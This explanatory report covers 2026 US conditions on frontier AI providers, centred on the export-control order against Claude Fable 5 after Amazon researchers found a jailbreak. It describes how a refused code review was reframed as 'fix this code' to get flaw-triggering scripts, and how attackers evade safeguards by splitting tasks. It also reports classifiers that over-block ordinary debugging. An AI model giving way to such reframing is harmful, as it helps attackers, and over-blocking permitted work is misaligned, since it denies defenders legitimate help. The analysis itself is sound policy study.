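# Regulatory conditions on frontier AI providers: advance access, incident sharing and joint classification of flaws

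## Frontier AI models, their safeguards and the three kinds of condition

A frontier AI provider is one of the few companies that develop and offer AI models at or near the current limit of capability. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, lists the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry-funded non-profit he directs: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the United States these companies had largely decided for themselves when to release a model and what it should refuse to do, but in 2026 governments began to attach conditions to release. A provider may have to show a new model to officials before customers get it, report misuse within a short time, or grade flaws on a scale that it shares with its rivals. Some of these conditions are law and others are promises. Anthropic, which develops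 the Claude models, published one set of promises on the day the US government lifted an order that had taken its newest models off the market.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Governments were prompted to act by AI models' ability to hack. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A software vulnerability is a flaw in ordinary software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it.

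Earlier models could find vulnerabilities but were poor at writing exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos Preview to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. To find new flaws, the researchers usually put a program and its source code in a sealed container, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability, and let it experiment. Another copy of the model then judged whether the bug report was real and interesting. Anthropic engineers with no security training left the model working overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. Nobody had trained the model specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues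 attributed the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which suggests that other providers' models would acquire it too.

Those are the company's own measurements, but Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems. A newer version of the model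 later completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Meserole told Congress that Mythos Preview continued an existing trend. In early 2025 researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models began the year at around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. He also noted that AI systems had been finding unknown vulnerabilities since 2024. His argument is good for coding and finding flaws but weaker for exploits, where the Firefox result rose from 2 to 181 between one model and the next. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploits were what worried Anthropic most. The AI Security Institute also shortened its estimate of how long hacking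 ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a closed group, under the name Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. By June 2 roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In the same post Anthropic conceded that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model and that,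 to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards it now considered sufficient.

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks three days later. The concern was systemic risk, because Anthropic had reported flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and banks rely on the same software.

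### Layers of safeguards, and ways past them

A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using a model for harm. Providers layer several safeguards because none is reliable alone, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. Anthropic uses four layers on Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Safety training teaches the model to refuse. The provider trains it on examples of requests to decline and then rewards it for safe answers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that this method changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, so a hostile prompt or further training can bring it back out.

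Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. This is difficult because attack and defence look much alike. Fable 5's classifiers should block ransomware and other plainly criminal work. They should also block exploit development, although professional testers do it every day, because the classifiers cannot verify who is asking or with what authority. Requests to fix a known bug should go through. Some tasks fall between these categories, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests in this zone, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attackers but also blocks more honest programmers, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The system passes risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a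 weaker model, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

Access controls determine who may use a model and how many of its other safeguards stay on for them. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and at launch only vetted defenders could use it. Since October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers of access for security work. An individual researcher can enter the lowest tier with a government identity document. The highest tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Each organisation can have up to 25 users by default, and the US government is involved in reviewing every application. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that OpenAI also vets users for its most capable hacking models. Vetting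 can fail when applicants fake credentials or a trusted organisation employs an untrustworthy person.

Monitoring uses staff and software to search past use for patterns that no single request reveals, such as an account whose questions about one exploit grow more specific. These patterns matter because an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Monitoring is slow, however, and the provider has to keep records of what customers did.

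A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to jailbreaks. If that is right, regulators can usefully ask only how serious each jailbreak is and how quickly the people who can respond learn of it.

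### Vulnerability, jailbreak, incident

A software vulnerability is a fault in ordinary software. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old example in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer acknowledges data from another, it reports which range of bytes it has received. OpenBSD checked the end of that range but not its start. An attacker could crash the machine remotely by sending an impossible starting point that caused an arithmetic error. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

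A jailbreak is a fault in a model's safeguards. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After officials learned of the researchers' report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

An incident is an event in which a model causes or nearly causes harm, or someone misuses it. Meserole described an incident from autumn 2025 in which an attacker built malware that used general-purpose AI models to write malicious functions on demand.

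The Amazon case shows how people come to confuse jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities, since the report was about a jailbreak that produced a list of vulnerabilities. Whoever maintains the faulty software has to fix the vulnerabilities, while only Anthropic can fix the jailbreak. The two can also differ in seriousness. A vulnerability may be grave while the jailbreak that exposed it is trivial, if any other model would have found the same flaw without being jailbroken.

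### How the software industry handles a flaw

For software vulnerabilities there is a settled routine, coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. Going by CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, a case runs roughly like this:

1. A researcher reports the flaw to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that can help when a maker does not answer.
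2. The maker or coordinator checks whether the report is correct. CERT/CC may decline a case.
3. An embargo begins, during which those who know of the flaw keep it quiet while the maker prepares a repair.
4. The flaw receives a CVE number, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everybody can be sure they are discussing the same one. Many software makers have authority to assign these numbers for their own products.
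5. The maker or another analyst usually gives it a CVSS score, from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score has known weaknesses, but it gives users a first idea of what to repair soonest.
6. The maker finishes the patch and, where possible, passes it privately to companies whose products contain the same code.
7. On the agreed date the maker and the finder publish, and users install the patch.

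CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* normally limits the embargo to 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. The centre publishes sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC justifies the deadline by arguing that, without responsible disclosure, finders often feel they must go public to force a maker to act. Anthropic gives makers up to 90 days, plus another 45, for the flaws that Mythos Preview finds.

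AI has strained this routine. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. The slow part is now people checking reports and writing fixes.

Jailbreaks fit the routine badly. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise against counting a mere bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, with exceptions such as when the technique is fundamentally ineffective. A safety classifier looks like a clear example of imperfect detection, so most jailbreaks would probably get no CVE number. They also can't be patched in the usual sense. The provider retrains a classifier, which blocks the trick most of the time but may also block honest requests more often. When the Amazon report arrived, the AI industry had no agreed counterpart to CVSS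 for jailbreaks.

### Three conditions and three degrees of force

Frontier models are now subject to three kinds of condition. Advance access gives a government, or testers it chooses, a model before general release, so that they can learn what it can do and probe its safeguards while the provider can still change them. Rapid sharing means a provider reports jailbreaks, misuse and incidents soon after discovering them, so that others can act before the same method is used against them. Joint classification means companies and officials grade flaws on one scale or send them through one clearinghouse, which receives, checks and ranks reports, so that the most serious flaws get attention first. The clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026 covers software vulnerabilities, while the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are developing covers jailbreaks.

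Any of the three conditions can be more or less binding, and a provider can refuse a voluntary one. Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A model is covered if its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order expressly creates no licensing power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers may decline. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) gives more weight to the classified benchmarks and government-managed review window that the order establishes. With those in place, it would be easier to make participation mandatory later.

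A condition negotiated under threat is voluntary on paper, but the company agrees to it while the government holds, or has just used, a power that can hurt the company. The main example is Anthropic's commitments of June 30, 2026, which include earlier government access to models and safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and work towards a common industry standard. Anthropic announced them as the export controls ended, after 18 days. The threat's effect is hard to judge because Anthropic had already worked with US government testers for nearly two years and presented the new commitments partly as a continuation of that work.

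A provider must meet a condition set by statute whether or not it consents or is on good terms with the government of the day. California and New York have incident-reporting laws of this kind, and the European Union has its own binding rules. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could cite only proposed legislation for compulsory federal testing before release.

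## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and the terms on which it was lifted

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The US government had never before forced a company to withdraw a frontier model. Commerce let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation.

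### Release and shutdown, June 9 to 12

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch and found no universal jailbreak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's own review and testing raised no significant concerns. Anthropic maintains that the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

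Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two sides had since quarrelled over access to Mythos. Drawing partly on Washington Post reporting, Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

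Soon after the release, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

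The events of Friday, June 12, followed quickly (times are Eastern):

- At 1:15 p.m. administration officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down its most advanced models, citing a national security concern that they did not define.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but made no commitment to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", a senior White House official recalled in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).
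- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the controls.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The 90 minutes ran out well before the letter arrived, so Anthropic first turned down a request and then obeyed an order. The two sides describe the refusal differently. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter contained no details of the concern. Both accounts could be accurate, because a request for more evidence would have looked like a refusal to officials who wanted the model down that afternoon.

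### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

Export controls restrict what may leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. A company can usually check public rules to see whether it needs a licence. BIS can instead send an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction.

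BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that those letters typically concern sales to particular Chinese customers and that a public rule often follows. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national. It required a licence to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them within the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

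An is-informed letter also lets BIS act quickly, because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, do not have to sign off on it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review in Anthropic's case and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. The term "foreign person" excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents but includes, for example, a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa or a French tourist using a chatbot.

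Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to learn their nationality in real time, whereas a company that sells machine tools can check a few hundred buyers. An internet address can indicate a user's country but not citizenship or immigration status. The order took effect immediately and also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because each mistake could bring criminal penalties, the only safe way to comply was to cut off access for everyone.

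Officials may have wanted this result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government meant to block Fable 5 for everyone, Americans included, and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. The timing supports this. At 1:15 p.m. officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down for all users, American and foreign, and they turned to export controls only when Anthropic did not do so.

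### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 runs on servers, and its users send prompts and receive answers but never receive its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Lutnick's order therefore depended on treating the use of a hosted model as an export of the model itself, an interpretation that is doubtful according to most of the published legal analysis.

The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that does not reveal the underlying technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.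 All three are still on the bureau's website. The paper also mentions the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions that current rules don't cover such access, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt rather than to create a power.

Commerce could reasonably reply that access to a model can transfer part of its ability through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to the model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this with Claude. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code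 from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into a release. This is a persuasive reading of the regulations, but a less persuasive account of the danger if distillation works as well as Anthropic's warnings suggest.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein raised another possibility, that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models, not on particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that answers would help develop.

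The legal grounds that Lutnick cited also have problems. One of the grounds is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for this concern, but found no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

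The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process they read the section as requiring. Kessler later said that is-informed letters need no interagency review, which addresses the military-intelligence regulation but does not answer the members' question about the statute.

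Commerce probably had a stronger legal case for applying the order to Anthropic's foreign engineers. Some of them work directly with the weights, and the essay in the Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a person access to weights is probably a release of technology. The case for applying the order to ordinary customers looks weak. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether the order was legal.

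### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon paper because Anthropic privately asked for her opinion. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gathered open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test whether a repair works.

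A script that tests a repair has to trigger the original flaw, so it can also show an attacker how to trigger it on an unpatched machine. This is probably why people could describe the same result as either defensive work or exploit code. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, said the bypass gave access to the ability to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits. If Moussouris described the paper correctly, that overstates what the researchers demonstrated, since they already knew about the flaws.

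Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. It reported on June 30 that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, on the one piece of exploit code in the Amazon report, and all of them reproduced it. Anyone who wanted this help could therefore get it elsewhere, without a jailbreak. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but several of the models are publicly available, so Amazon or the government could easily have checked its findings.

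On June 14, security executives led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, sent an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. According to SC Media, they called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which nobody should regard as an offensive ability. More than 80 people signed at first, and Fortune (2026) later counted over 125, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former AI officer at the NSA. However, Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read the paper. The letter is therefore weak evidence about what the Amazon researchers did, though it is good evidence that defenders value this kind of help.

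Moussouris also predicted that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence, because asking a model to repair code is an ordinary request. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It conceded that the classifier also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is the kind of drawback Moussouris had predicted.

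Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate alongside the 99% figure, so it is unclear how much legitimate work its classifiers block. The blocked technique closely resembles debugging and repairing known flaws, which Anthropic wants the classifiers to allow. Within days of the model's return, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. In July Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders. Stamos warned that security companies unable to build products on restricted American models would turn to Chinese ones. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* quotes his warning but calls it overreaching in places, because Opus and a rival OpenAI model remained better than the Chinese alternatives for most such products.

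The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong". The law firm Spencer Fane treated this as independent validation, but the public has only Anthropic's account of the verdict. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the government stepped in.

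### The government's reasons

Sacks argued on June 13 that Fable 5 had the same underlying hacking ability as Mythos 5, and that only its safeguards kept that ability from general use. He wrote that the jailbreak had got past those safeguards and that the administration had issued the order "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. A White House official said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

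On this view, it matters little that the first bypass turned up only simple bugs. Outside researchers had found it within about two days of release, and officials could not know that Friday how much further somebody might take it. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models only partly answers this worry, because it covered what the technique had produced so far and not what an attacker could build on it. The thousands of hours of testing that found no universal jailbreak are a better answer, but they cannot rule one out, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find one eventually.

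The government also gave reasons that had little to do with the Amazon paper. Lutnick wrote to Amodei that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

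These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic can repair a jailbreak, but only the government can strengthen its own systems, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would not stop a foreign intelligence service from getting into a trusted partner's Mythos account. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. The dispute over Anthropic's list of partners may explain it better.

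Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct, telling Axios that the company had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen and had failed to honour the president's recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The complaint about the executive order is hard to support, since the order is voluntary and Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release.

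Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, suspected another motive. He told CyberScoop that the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable given the feud over military use and the fact that other companies' models stayed on the market although they could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such feud with the administration, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers. Hostility may have affected how abruptly the government treated Anthropic without being the reason it acted.

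Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI thought as highly of the safeguards as Anthropic reported, that answer is hard to reconcile with the decision unless the government believed that even very strong safeguards were insufficient for a model this capable. The government could have made that argument openly, but the June 12 letter did not include it.

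### From negotiation to return, June 13 to July 1

Amodei spent the weekend after the order trying to get it reversed, and by Sunday Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. On Monday, June 15, they met officials at the Commerce Department, and Cairncross joined them. The talks reached an impasse on Tuesday. Press accounts gathered by Herrera and Nolan suggest that one cause was officials' insistence on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no company can build.

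The dispute then moved from whether Anthropic could prevent every jailbreak to how the two sides should judge each one. On June 18 Politico reported that they were working on a deal to restore both models and jointly develop a framework to decide when a jailbreak is dangerous. The House members who wrote to Lutnick that day asked what criteria he would apply to lift the controls and who would decide.

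Mythos 5 returned first. On Friday, June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the exemption covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public model, Fable 5, but Commerce could name every organisation that would have it. Commerce could not identify all the users of Fable 5, who remained without access.

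On June 30, Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models and withdrawn the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement and notes that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests a licensing role, though the government's own executive order disclaims any licensing of AI models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, but its foreign Mythos partners had to wait for further talks.

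The shutdown affected many people who had no part in the dispute. Commerce neither notified Anthropic's customers nor asked for their views before imposing or lifting the controls. Security teams using the models to repair software lost access to them overnight. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some lawmakers in Europe called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason to build European models.

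### Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's four commitments

Two documents from June 30 set out the terms. Lutnick addressed his withdrawal letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who had led the negotiations. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic and quotes the letter's closing paragraph. Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day. The table compares the two documents by subject.

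| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's post | What someone could check | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | Investigate significant jailbreaks and give officials the new safeguards to test | Whether officials received the safeguards | "Quickly", for the investigation |
| New models | Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Give officials early access to models and safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Whether access came before release | Before broad release, with no number of days |
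| Reporting | Inform the government of malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse; share threat intelligence; join the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Membership of the clearinghouse; when officials received each report | Threat reports before publication; other notices "quickly" |
| Joint research | No separate term | Set up dedicated teams and provide a "significant compute allocation" | Whether the teams exist | None |
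| Industry standard | Covered only by the work on protocols and standards | Work with government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard | What evaluations and tools Anthropic contributes | None |
| Breach | Commerce may require a licence again | No penalty | Whether Commerce acts | None |

Anthropic's version is more specific and in places goes further. Lutnick's reporting term covers malicious activity by people who misuse a model. Anthropic also promised to report significant jailbreaks, which are flaws that people may not have used yet. Its promise to let officials test safeguards as well as models addresses the June dispute, because the Amazon paper concerned a safeguard.

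Officials can verify only a few of the terms: whether Anthropic joined the clearinghouse, whether testers got a model before customers did, and whether a threat report reached the government before publication. The rest depend on adjectives such as "significant", which Anthropic did not define for either jailbreaks or computing power. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could eventually supply a definition for jailbreaks.

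Early access applies only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not say who decides whether a model qualifies. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* points out that the company seems to have released Claude Sonnet 5 on its own, without objection. That is sensible for a less capable model, but a borderline case would be harder because the company that wants to release the model may also be the one deciding whether officials need to see it first.

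None of the commitments gives a date or a number of hours. CERT/CC's 45-day limit for software vulnerabilities makes it clear when a company is late. Without such a limit, Anthropic and Commerce could disagree in good faith about whether a report that took four days was quick. Anthropic is most definite about the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It will begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

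Lutnick was clearer about what could follow a breach. Commerce kept the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement, should circumstances change", or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a similar reservation from his letter of June 26, but that one mentioned only a change in circumstances. Four days later, Commerce added Anthropic's conduct as a separate reason. Since a change in circumstances was still sufficient, Commerce could reimpose the controls even if Anthropic kept all its commitments.

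Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) found no criteria for reimposing the controls and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also noted that the specific terms of the commitments have not been disclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Lutnick would judge Anthropic only by the three commitments in his letter or also by the four in the company's post. Spencer Fane also reports that on August 3 five senators asked the administration what standards it applies, how a company can challenge a restriction, and how officials will distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

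A second order would have the same legal weaknesses as the first, and Anthropic might defeat it in court. But a lawsuit takes months, and in June the company had to take its models down within hours. Anthropic had also filed to go public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the offering. These pressures give Anthropic good reason to keep its commitments even if no court would enforce them. In its June 30 post, the company asked for binding rules that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

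## The US government's review of new models before release

When Anthropic asked for rules that would apply equally to every frontier developer, the United States had only a voluntary scheme. President Trump had created it by Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. Commerce already had testing agreements with most of the leading developers, and the order added a second review route led by the security agencies.

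### Earlier testing agreements and the May draft

In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. It would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration later turned the institute into CAISI, which made further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

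That same month the White House was drafting an order that would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The version he signed in June allows up to 30 days, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes it as narrower.

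The dispute over the length of the review is understandable because the models improve so fast. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February that the best models' hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 7% in 14 days, 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90 days. If a developer waited three months, a rival could overtake its model before launch, while a 30-day wait would set the developer back much less.

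### The terms of the order

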